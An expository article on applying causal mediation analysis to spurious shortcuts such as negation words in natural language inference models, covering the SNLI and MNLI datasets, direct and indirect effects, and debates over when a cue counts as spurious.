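# Causal mediation analysis of spurious shortcuts in natural language inference models

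## Natural language inference, gold labels, and direct and indirect effects

In natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognizing textual entailment, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Researchers use the task to test whether a system has grasped what sentences mean, because little else should help with it. The system does not have to write text, search a database or keep track of a conversation. Neural networks can now score above 90% on the standard datasets, but some of that accuracy may come from surface features such as the word "not", which appear more often with one answer than with the others.

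Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Much of it comes from epidemiology, where a typical question is how much of a drug's benefit comes through an intermediate change in the patient. In natural language inference, the cause is a surface feature of the text, the effect is the model's answer, and the intermediate step is the correct answer. Adding "not" to a sentence often changes the correct answer, and a good model should respond to that change. The method is meant to separate this response from a tendency to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears.

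### How people wrote the datasets

Most of the work on this question uses two collections of sentence pairs, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) and the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI). One SNLI premise, which Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, use as their illustration, runs "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It comes with a hypothesis for each label:

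- Entailment: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." One woman and two men make three.
- Neutral: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." Perhaps she is, but the premise gives no motive.
- Contradiction: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Someone who sells sticks takes money for them.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how SNLI was collected. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and were asked to write three more captions for the same photo, one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick"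 as the possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. About 2,500 workers took part, and the corpus contains 570,152 pairs.

Bowman and colleagues did not show workers the photo, but they asked for captions of a single scene, which largely settled whether workers should read two sentences as describing the same event. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but both can be true if they describe different ones.

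Captions rarely involve time, belief or possibility. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore built MNLI with the same procedure but took the premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction. 387 annotators worked on its roughly 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those genres and a "mismatched" one from the other five.

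In both projects, workers received a label and then wrote a sentence to fit it. One of the quickest ways to write a false sentence is to add "not" to a true one. Gururangan and colleagues conjecture that habits like this left patterns in the data, which they call annotation artifacts. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses in SNLI, and both appear in the instructions' example about the dogs.

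The *gold label* is the answer that a dataset treats as correct. For part of the data, it is decided by a vote. Bowman and colleagues sent about a tenth of their pairs to four more workers each, and used as gold any label that at least three of the five people, including the pair's author, had chosen. Williams and colleagues did the same for their development and test examples. In each corpus, all five people agreed on about 58% of the checked pairs, and about 2% of the pairs had no majority. Some of the gold labels are shaky. With the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three people voted neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the gold label is neutral. For the great majority of the training data, nobody voted, and the gold label is the one the pair's author was told to write for.

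Both corpora are still used for evaluation, for example in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026). *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) reports that RoBERTa-large, a network trained on the task, reaches about 93% accuracy on SNLI and 91% on MNLI, while GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose language model given only a prompt, reaches about 88% and 83%.

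### How a negation word misleads a model

A *cue* is a surface property of the input that is statistically associated with a label. Negation words are the standard example, and another is a large overlap in vocabulary between the two sentences. A *shortcut* is a model's use of a cue in a way that does not depend on what the sentences mean together. Finding a cue in a dataset therefore does not establish that a model uses it as a shortcut.

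Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, went through a sample of the mistakes made by what was then the best model of its type on MNLI. One of its mistakes concerned this pair:

- Premise: "Enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of The Lion King dwindles."
- Hypothesis: "The broadway production of The Lion King is no longer enthusiastically attended."

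The gold label is entailment, but the model predicted contradiction. Naik and colleagues attribute this error to the "no" in "no longer", and attribute 13% of the sampled errors to strong negation words.

Training could plausibly produce such a model. In the MNLI training split that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses, only 1,521 of 206,175 examples are entailments that contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A model that never answered "entailment" when these words appeared would lose less than 1% of its training accuracy. A model trained on hypotheses alone does pick up the pattern. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the features it most strongly tied to contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

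Still, the Lion King error is only one example, and its diagnosis depends on someone reading the sentences and finding a plausible cause. The model may have failed to connect "dwindles" with falling attendance, and would then have failed without "no" as well. To find out, we have to compare the model's answer with the one it would have given without the word. This comparison is not enough in general, because removing "no" from many sentences also changes the gold label, in which case the model's answer should change too.

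### Causal graphs and interventions

In a *causal graph*, each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. We need only three variables here. Let A be 1 if the hypothesis contains the cue and 0 if it does not, let G be 1 if the gold label is contradiction, and let Y be 1 if the model predicts contradiction. An arrow runs from A to G because adding a negation can make a hypothesis false. Arrows also run from G to Y and directly from A to Y. G is then a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome, and the arrow from A to Y represents the shortcut.

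An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the system to respond. The usual notation is do(A = 1). For a cue it amounts to editing the sentence, and this can give a different result from looking up sentences that already contain the cue. Contradiction is common among SNLI hypotheses with "not" partly because workers who had been asked for a contradiction reached for the word. For the writing of the dataset one might well draw the arrow from the label to the word. When somebody edits a finished sentence, the word changes first and the label follows, and that is the situation the graph above describes. (Which graph is the right one matters a good deal for deciding when reliance on a cue is an error.)

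The definitions of direct and indirect effects come from Judea Pearl, who illustrates them in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) with a dispute over hiring. An applicant's sex may influence the employer's decision directly, and it may also influence the applicant's qualifications, which then influence the decision. Courts are concerned with the direct influence, so they ask whether the employer would have acted the same way had the applicant been of the other sex and everything else been equal. The question about shortcuts has the same structure, with the cue in place of sex, the gold label in place of qualifications, and the model's prediction in place of the hiring decision.

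Write Y(a) for the model's prediction when an intervention sets the cue to a, and G(a) for the gold label under the same intervention. Write Y(a, G(b)) for the prediction when the cue is a but the gold label is what it would have been had the cue been b. E stands for the average over sentence pairs. The *total effect* of adding the cue is

TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

It covers everything that happens to the prediction, by whatever route. The *natural direct effect* is

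NDE = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0)].

Here the cue appears but every pair keeps the gold label it had without the cue, so any change in the prediction must have bypassed the label. The *natural indirect effect* is

NIE = E[Y(0, G(1))] − E[Y(0)].

The *natural indirect effect* is measured by leaving the cue out and changing the gold labels to what they would be if it were added. Unlike the natural direct effect, the *controlled direct effect*, E[Y(1, g)] − E[Y(0, g)], fixes the gold label at one chosen value g for all pairs.

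The direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) compares deaths among confirmed cases in China and Italy in early March 2020. Italy had a lower fatality rate in every age group but a higher overall rate, by about 2.2 percentage points. Treating country as the cause and patients' age as the mediator explains this reversal. The direct effect of moving from China to Italy was negative, but Italy's cases were so much older that the positive indirect effect, more than 3 points, outweighed it. Similarly, a language model could have a sizeable shortcut even though a cue's total effect is small, if the direct and indirect effects offset each other.

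Quantities like Y(1, G(0)) combine two situations that never occur together, and one cannot in general read them off data. They become computable if no hidden factor influences two of the three variables at once. Pearl's formulas then need only ordinary conditional averages, summed over the values g of the gold label:

NDE = Σ [E(Y | A=1, G=g) − E(Y | A=0, G=g)] × P(G=g | A=0)

NIE = Σ E(Y | A=0, G=g) × [P(G=g | A=1) − P(G=g | A=0)]

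### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the cue is a negation word, and that the gold label is contradiction for 30% of pairs without it and for 60% of pairs with it. Suppose also that the model predicts contradiction with these probabilities:

| | Gold label is not contradiction (G=0) | Gold label is contradiction (G=1) |
|---|---|---|
| No negation word (A=0) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
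| Negation word (A=1) | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Without the cue, the model predicts contradiction at an overall rate of 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.31. With the cue, the rate is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.73. The total effect is the difference, 0.42.

To calculate the natural direct effect, we hold the labels at the 70/30 mix found without the cue and change only the model's response, which gives 0.7 × (0.40 − 0.10) + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.255. For the natural indirect effect, we hold the model's responses at those in the top row of the table and raise the share of contradictions from 0.3 to 0.6, which gives (0.80 − 0.10) × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.21.

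The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0.465, which is more than the total effect of 0.42, because the cue and the gold label *interact*, meaning that the effect of each on the prediction depends on the value of the other. The negation word raises the probability of a contradiction answer by 0.30 when the gold label is something else. When the gold label is contradiction, the model already answers correctly 80% of the time without the word, and adding it raises the probability by only 0.15. Likewise, a change in the gold label moves the prediction by 0.70 in sentences without the cue and by 0.55 in sentences with it. The natural indirect effect uses the 0.70, but when someone adds the cue, the labels change in sentences that now contain it, so the prediction moves by 0.55.

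*Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives a formula for the "mediated interaction", the difference between the total effect and the sum of the direct and indirect effects. It is the combined effect of the two influences minus the sum of their separate effects, multiplied by the change in the mediator. Here it is (0.95 − 0.40 − 0.80 + 0.10) × (0.6 − 0.3) = −0.045. Adding this to the sum of the direct and indirect effects gives the total effect, 0.465 − 0.045 = 0.42.

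One way to get parts that do add up is to take the natural direct effect and assign all of the remainder to the indirect route. The result is the *total indirect effect*:

TIE = TE − NDE = 0.42 − 0.255 = 0.165.

Multiplying the model's response to the label in sentences with the cue (0.55) by the shift in labels (0.3) gives the same number. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect of adding the cue minus the natural indirect effect of removing it. This reduces to the sum of the direct and indirect effects of adding the cue only in linear models.

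The effect could also be split the other way. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes "pure" from "total" versions of both the direct and indirect effects, depending on whether the variable held constant takes its value without the cause or with it. The total direct effect is the average of 0.30 and 0.15 over the 40/60 mix of labels, which is 0.21. Adding the pure indirect effect, also 0.21, gives 0.42. For the same model and data, the bypassing route therefore accounts for 61% of the cue's effect under one convention and 50% under the other. The percentage of an effect attributed to a shortcut means little unless the reader knows which convention was used.

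Interaction can be much stronger than this. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite a textbook example of a drug that activates a protein in the body and then needs that protein to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the protein has any effect without the other, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment works.

### The model never sees the gold label

The arrow from G to Y in the graph stands for any processing that makes the model's answer change when the relation between the meanings of the two sentences, which determines the gold label, changes. At prediction time the model receives only the two sentences, not the gold label, so changing a label in the test file from neutral to contradiction would not change the model's output.

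Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) treat the correct answer as a mediator in this sense in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*. They gave language models short arithmetic word problems, such as one about a man who has 12 trees and plants 13 more. A model should change its answer when new numbers change the correct result. When the new numbers give the same result, as 10 and 15 would, the answer should stay at 25, and Stolfo and colleagues count any change as a direct effect of the numbers.

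Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, applied the scheme to NLI. They use only pairs such as "I do not have any sugar" and "I do not have any brown sugar", where two related terms fill the same sentence frame and a simple rule determines the gold label. Their graph has desired paths that reach the prediction through the gold label and undesired paths that bypass it. They point out that no feasible intervention isolates the effect that interests them most, which runs through the gold label, but they can measure the total effect and compare it with the unwanted direct effects.

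The direct effect is easier to measure because one can look for edits that insert a cue without changing the label. Naik and colleagues appended "and false is not true" to hypotheses, which adds a "not" but no information. Making such an edit on pairs that all share one gold label gives a controlled direct effect. If the cue and the label interact, however, subtracting this from the total effect does not give the indirect effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that the remainder then has no meaningful causal interpretation. In the invented example, the two controlled direct effects are 0.30 and 0.15, and neither equals the 0.165 obtained by weighting them by the labels the pairs had before the edit. Subtracting one or the other would leave an "indirect effect" of 0.12 or 0.27.

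The indirect effect is also limited as a measure of understanding, because it includes every model response that accompanies a change of gold label. If an edit that turns a neutral pair into a contradiction also introduces a second, untracked cue, and the model responds to that cue, the analysis counts that response as a response to meaning. A large indirect effect is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than a large direct effect is of a shortcut.

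Natural effects are hard to estimate in medicine because a doctor cannot both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, note that networks don't have this problem, since a researcher can run one on the same input under any intervention. Instead of the gold label, they use neurons and other internal parts of the network as mediators, which a researcher can set directly.

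## When a cue counts as spurious: arguments from causal models

Splitting a cue's effect into two routes is useful only if one of them is a mistake. When the gold label is the mediator, the route that bypasses it is the mistake. Some researchers instead treat any statistical link between a single word and a label as spurious, and others require the prediction to stay the same whenever the cue changes. The causal graph is also problematic because the people who wrote SNLI and MNLI knew the label before they wrote the hypothesis.

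### Correlations with single words

The strictest view comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, all simple correlations between an input feature and a label are spurious. "Amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent speaker knows that negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse it, and would not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature, taken alone, carries any information about the label. With two labels this means

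p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ,

and with the three labels of NLI it means one third for each label. On this view, a model that exploits any departure from these values has learned something about the people who made the dataset, and nothing about how words combine into meanings.

They also model how the departures arise. A writer draws examples from an unbiased pool and, whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative example, discards it with probability r and draws another. If r is 0.5, then out of 100 examples with the word, the writer keeps the 50 positive ones and 25 of the negative ones, so two thirds of those kept are positive. In general, the positive share is 1/(2 − r). Collecting more data from the same writers makes the bias easier to detect but does not bring the share back to one half.

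This leads to a statistical test. For a word that occurs n times and accompanies some label in a share p̂ of those cases, Gardner and colleagues compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

with p₀ = 1/3 for SNLI, and they set the threshold high enough to allow for testing 28,000 words at once. By this formula, a word that occurs 100 times has to go with one label about 57% of the time to count as an artifact. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, about 36% is enough. The test therefore picks up very ordinary words. "For" and "to" have the highest scores for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

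To test whether a model absorbs such weak patterns, they gave ALBERT, trained on SNLI, pairs that were empty except for one word. The 50 words most strongly tied to a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 most weakly tied to it. They concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural. The result shows that the model favours a label when it has no other evidence, but it could still process full sentences properly.

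Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the standard is both too weak and too strong. Their example training set has two positive phrases, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". Each word occurs once with each label, so the set passes the test for single words. A model can still memorize the word pairs, and will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing word pairs too would remove the only signal in this set. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text leaves no signal.

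They also doubt that anyone should want this. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader needs such default assumptions when the text leaves something out. The objection is somewhat persuasive for NLI, because Bowman and colleagues told their workers to rely on the caption and their knowledge of the world.

### A toy grammar for restaurant reviews

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares the correlational standard with a causal one. It uses an artificial language in which every sentence consists of a food, a "was" that may be negated, and an adjective. The sentiment depends only on the last two.

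Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. The grammar produces a positive sentence about pizza with probability (1 + α)/4 and a negative one with probability (1 − α)/4, and for sushi the two probabilities are reversed. If α is 0.6, they are 0.4 and 0.1, so four out of five pizza sentences are positive. "Pizza" now predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" doesn't change the sentiment. A model that relies on the word will do badly wherever reviewers have the opposite tastes.

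The reverse case needs two more numbers. A positive sentence combines a plain "was" with a favourable adjective with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated "was" with an unfavourable one. A negative sentence combines a plain "was" with an unfavourable adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated "was" with a favourable one. If both numbers are one half, these four sentences are equally common:

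| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious. | positive |
| The pizza was not disappointing. | positive |
| The pizza was disappointing. | negative |
| The pizza was not delicious. | negative |

"Not" occurs once with each label, and so does each adjective. No single word predicts the sentiment, yet deleting "not" or swapping the adjective always reverses it. A dataset can thus meet the standard of Gardner and colleagues while its labels depend on words that count as uninformative under that standard.

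This balance is also hard to achieve. "Not" is uninformative if β₊ = β₋, and the adjectives are uninformative if β₊ = 1 − β₋, so both conditions hold only when β₊ = β₋ = 1/2. If people negate a tenth of their sentences, whatever their opinion, then positive adjectives such as "delicious" appear in 90% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones, which hardly anyone would call a bias. Eisenstein concludes that correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a cue to be spurious, and that finding the harmful cues requires knowledge of the task. He adds that although concern about "not" in NLI did much to start this literature, neither the correlational nor the causal standard gives any reason to treat "not" differently from "delicious".

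### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) applies the causal standard to NLI. In one example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". If "not" is blanked out, nobody can tell what the label should be. By contrast, replacing the director's name in a film review leaves the sentiment unchanged.

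They describe the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. In the notation of the mediation graph, with w for the rest of the text, the *probability of necessity* is

PN = P(G(0) = 0 | A = 1, G = 1, w),

the chance that a contradiction with the cue would stop being one if something else stood in the cue's place. The *probability of sufficiency* is

PS = P(G(1) = 1 | A = 0, G = 0, w),

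the chance that inserting the cue into a pair that lacks it, and is not a contradiction, would produce one. Both depend on the context. With the premise "The woman was happy" and a hypothesis in which the woman angrily remarks "This will not work!", the contradiction comes from the anger, and "not" is unnecessary. Joshi and colleagues therefore average over contexts.

They define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency. They note that almost every feature in language is somewhat spurious by this measure, because some context can always override it. Necessity is therefore more informative than sufficiency. Among features with low sufficiency, it separates those that are irrelevant to the label from those that a reader must use together with other words.

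To estimate necessity, they masked the feature, had the language model RoBERTa-large fill the gap with something different, and labelled the altered pairs themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap (a hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise) and 0 for punctuation, a "!!" they had added to MNLI hypotheses so that it correlated with the neutral label. In their overlap example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis makes the pair neutral, but "An actor paid the doctor" is still entailed.

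These figures come from 20 randomly chosen examples. Even if each figure rests on all 20, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.56 to 0.94 for negation and 0.46 to 0.88 for overlap, which separates both from punctuation but not from each other. The estimates also depend on the replacement word, since changing "not" to "also" changes the label but changing it to "never" usually does not. Joshi and colleagues give no estimates for sufficiency and rely on the evident fact that many pairs contain a negation, or share most of their words, and have some other label.

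In the mediation graph, the planted "!!" has no arrow to the gold label, so any effect it has on the prediction is a direct effect and an error. A negation word does have such an arrow, so some of its effect on the prediction is what we would want from a model that understands the sentences.

### Why a model should not be invariant to negation

A popular way of testing for shortcuts is to change something irrelevant in the input, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and see whether the prediction moves. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a definition. Let Z be the property that ought not to matter, and X(z) the text as it would have been with Z set to z. They call a model f *counterfactually invariant* to Z when its output is the same for every version of the text:

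f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A model's prediction should be invariant to adding "!!", but not to adding negation. If the premise is "A man is sleeping", the gold label is entailment for the hypothesis "A man is sleeping" and contradiction for "A man is not sleeping". A model that is invariant to negation gives the same answer to both, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

Veitch and colleagues do not claim that invariance is always desirable. They call an association *purely spurious* when, roughly, the words that change with Z tell the reader nothing further about the label. In that case, and under some further conditions, the best invariant predictor also does best in the worst new domain. Otherwise, the invariant predictor discards words that would have been useful in every domain. Joshi and colleagues reply that purely spurious associations are the less common case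 in language tasks.

The requirement that fits a negation word is weaker. Adding the cue should not change the prediction unless it changes the label. In the notation used for direct and indirect effects, this is Y(1, g) = Y(0, g) for each label g. The total effect need not be zero. In the invented example with negation words, the cue raises the share of contradictions by 30 percentage points, so a model that always answered correctly would have a total effect of 0.30, all of it through the label. The model in the example had a total effect of 0.42.

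*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) applies a similar idea to training. It proposes estimating a feature's true effect on the label and using that estimate as a target, penalizing the model when its own response to the feature differs. Older methods that remove a feature's influence altogether are the special case where the target effect is zero. However, a model can match the size of the effect by the wrong route. For example, it could reach a total effect of 0.30 by answering "contradiction" to the wrong 30% of the edited sentences.

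Dividing features into good and bad ones does not help either. Rozanova and colleagues include in their graph the monotonicity of the sentence frame, meaning whether replacing a word with a more general one preserves or reverses entailment. This is a property of meaning, and the gold label depends on it. They still draw an arrow for an unwanted direct effect of monotonicity on the prediction, because a model might detect a frame that reverses entailment and then always predict "not entailed".

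### The label came before the hypothesis

This assumes that the cue affects the gold label, but the workers who wrote SNLI and MNLI examples started from the label. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) give the rule that whatever came first is usually the cause, provided that the people who produced the rest worked from it. Predicting the effect from the cause is *causal* learning, and the reverse is *anti-causal*. For example, predicting the intent behind a text is anti-causal if the author stated the intent before writing, and causal if other people annotated the intent after reading the text.

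The direction can matter in practice. In a survey of published results, Jin and colleagues found that adding unlabelled text to the training data improved performance by an average of 1.70% in 50 anti-causal cases and 0.04% in 55 causal ones, although they warn that uneven research effort may have exaggerated the gap. They do not classify NLI, but by their rule SNLI and MNLI are anti-causal. Veitch and colleagues treat MNLI that way because workers wrote text to reflect a given label. Eisenstein calls the question of direction "somewhat vexed", since one can also think of the label as coming from an annotator who reads the text, whatever the writer had in mind.

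Taken literally, the anti-causal reading makes the mediation graph unusable, because changing an effect does not change its cause. If somebody adds "not" to a finished hypothesis, the label the worker was given stays the same. The cue would then have no effect on the label, and every response to "not", even a correct one, would count as a shortcut.

Distinguishing the label assigned to a worker from the label that careful readers would give the finished pair resolves the problem. The assigned label shapes the text, and the text determines the readers' label. Only the readers' label can mediate the effect of an edit. The two labels usually agree. Among the pairs that other workers checked, the majority vote matched the assigned label for 91.2% in SNLI and 92.6% in MNLI.

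Jin and colleagues urge data collectors to record the causal direction of their data, and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats the advice. MNLI partly does this for its development and test sets, whose files list the writer's label separately from the four readers' labels.

The requested label is also a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlate even when neither affects the other. Given the caption "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country", one worker wrote "The man is sleeping" as the false sentence. "The man is swimming" would have been just as false. If "sleeping" is more common in contradictions than "swimming", that is because workers think of it more readily when asked for a false sentence. Similarly, a worker who adds "not" on request may also change the place or the activity, so if we only count hypotheses with "not",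 we attribute the effects of all these changes to that word.

The error can be large. Suppose the shares of contradictions in the invented example, 30% without a negation word and 60% with one, came from counting sentences in a corpus, but adding a negation word to the sentences without one would raise their share of contradictions only to 45%. If the model responds as before, the natural indirect effect is 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105, half of the 0.21 calculated from the counts.

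Veitch and colleagues show that the direction of causation also determines what an invariant model looks like in ordinary data. If the label causes the text, its predictions are independent of the cue among pairs with the same label. If the text causes the label and the cue and the label share a hidden cause, its predictions are independent of the cue overall. The two conditions generally conflict. In the invented example, the first would require the model to predict contradiction equally often whether or not the cue is present, both among pairs whose gold label is contradiction (the rates were 80% and 95%) and among the other pairs (10% and 40%). The second would require the overall rates to be equal (they were 31% and 73%).

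They tried both conditions as training penalties on MNLI, with negation words as the cue, and grouped examples by label and the presence or absence of negation. Penalizing differences within each label clearly raised accuracy in the worst group and slightly lowered overall accuracy. Penalizing overall differences brought no improvement over ordinary training. They predicted this result for anti-causal data, but there is a simpler explanation. A model that is always right satisfies the condition within labels, but it violates the overall condition whenever contradictions are more common among negated hypotheses, so the overall penalty discourages correct answers.

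### What it takes to identify the two effects

Pearl's formulas assume that no hidden factor influences any two of the three variables. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) splits this into three assumptions, one for each pair of variables. It adds a fourth, *cross-world independence*, which requires that the prediction a sentence pair would receive with a given cue and label be independent of the gold label it would have had under the other setting of the cue. All four need to hold only after adjusting for the other variables the researcher has measured.

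In a corpus like SNLI, the requested label breaks the assumptions about the cue because it influences both the cue and the other words, and the prediction and the readers' label both depend on those other words. The usual remedy for such a confounder is to compare only examples with the same requested label. That fails here because the gold label on record for most training pairs is the requested one, which leaves hardly any variation in the mediator. Among the checked pairs, the majority overruled the writer in only 6.8% of cases in SNLI and 5.6% in MNLI.

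Editing the cue into or out of randomly chosen sentences solves this part of the problem, since the writer no longer decides where the cue appears. The other words in the sentence are still a problem. For example, "sleeping" can make a hypothesis false and can also push the model towards contradiction by itself, in which case it influences both the gold label and the prediction.

Pearl would handle this with an experiment that sets both the cause and the mediator. But nobody can change the gold label of a sentence pair without changing its text. The experimenter has to choose another text with the desired cue and label, and the model may behave differently across the many texts that qualify. Strictly speaking, Y(1, g) has no definite value until someone specifies how to produce the text.

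Cross-world independence can fail even in an ideal experiment. Suppose that half of all pairs are not contradictions without "not", and that adding the word while holding their label at "not contradiction" raises the model's probability of answering "contradiction" by 60 points. The other half are already contradictions, and adding the word to these has no effect on the model, whatever the label. The natural direct effect is the average of 60 and 0, or 30 points. Suppose also that the word has no average effect when the label is held at "contradiction". An analyst who does not know about the two kinds of pairs then finds an average effect of 30 points at the label "not contradiction" and 0 at "contradiction". Weighting these by the 50/50 mix of labels gives 15 points, half the true value. Pearl shows that the formula gives the correct value if the analyst can record which kind each pair belongs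 to and average within each kind first.

These problems are smaller when a rule determines the label. In the pairs that Rozanova and colleagues use, the gold label follows from the monotonicity of the frame and the relation between the two inserted terms. In the word problems of Stolfo and colleagues, it follows from the numbers and the operation. No writer was asked to produce text for a given label, and a computer can find many edits that keep or change the label. However, this approach covers only a narrow range of sentences. Researchers also still choose the causal graph they use as a standard. Stolfo and colleagues say they do not claim to know how people solve such problems, only that their graph is a reasonable way to judge a model.

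### Direct effects from harder examples

A nonzero direct effect does not have to come from a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues point out that a necessary word does its work in combination with others, and that some combinations are harder than others. For a negated hypothesis to follow from a premise, the premise often has to contain a negation itself or a word of opposite meaning, like "dwindles" in the Lion King example. A model that is weak on opposites will get such pairs wrong even if it has no special tendency to connect "no" with contradiction. The same goes for word overlap. To see that living in the northern part of Canada means staying in a cold place, a model needs geography, while a pair that differs only in "whole" and "entire" needs a synonym. (They make the same argument about challenge sets and about training on balanced data.)

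The pattern of errors helps somewhat to tell the two apart. Suppose that a model has no shortcut but is right on 90% of pairs without a negation word and 80% of pairs with one, whatever the gold label, and that whenever it is wrong about a pair that is not a contradiction, it answers "contradiction". Adding a negation word then raises the rate of "contradiction" answers from 10% to 20% among pairs that are not contradictions and lowers it from 90% to 80% among contradictions. A shortcut from negation to contradiction would raise both rates, as in the invented example, where they rose from 10% to 40% and from 80% to 95%.

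Even that pattern is not conclusive, because a pair's difficulty may depend on its label. "The man is not sleeping" is one of the easiest contradictions of "The man is sleeping", while an entailed sentence with "not" usually takes more work. A model could therefore show a rise in both rates just because it does better on easier pairs. Attributing the rise to the word itself requires sentence pairs that differ in the cue but match in their label and in how much reasoning they require.

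## Cues found in benchmark statistics and challenge sets

Researchers found most of the known cues without matched pairs of this kind. Some counted how often words and sentence shapes occur with each gold label in SNLI and MNLI. Others built *challenge sets*, test sets in which a known cue no longer predicts the label, and looked for models that did badly on them.

### The main cues

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, and McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give these examples of common cues:

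| Cue | Usual label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word | contradiction | A boy in a large pool | Nobody is in a pool |
| Generic words | entailment | A dog runs in a field | An animal is outside |
| Unstated purpose | neutral | Guy on his dirt bike doing tricks | The man is practicing for BMX |
| All hypothesis words occur in the premise | entailment | The judge was paid by the actor | The actor paid the judge |
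| Hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | entailment | Angry tourists helped the lawyer | Tourists helped the lawyer |
| Hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | entailment | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted | The judges shouted |

The labels in the table are all correct. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, an artifact does not make any single example wrong. The problem is that the dataset has too many examples of the same kind.

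Workers who had to write a true sentence often replaced "guitar" with "instrument", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". To write one that might be true, they added adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", or superlatives such as "favorite". Contradictions have cues besides negation. "Sleeping" rules out almost any activity, and "cat" is common probably because so many of the SNLI photos show dogs. But each of these words appears in only a small part of the data. None of the five words most indicative of contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of the contradicting hypotheses in SNLI, or 7.6% in MNLI.

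Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers produced many entailed hypotheses just by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of premise words, compared with 0.2% of the others. Because the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of the hypotheses made up entirely of premise words are entailed.

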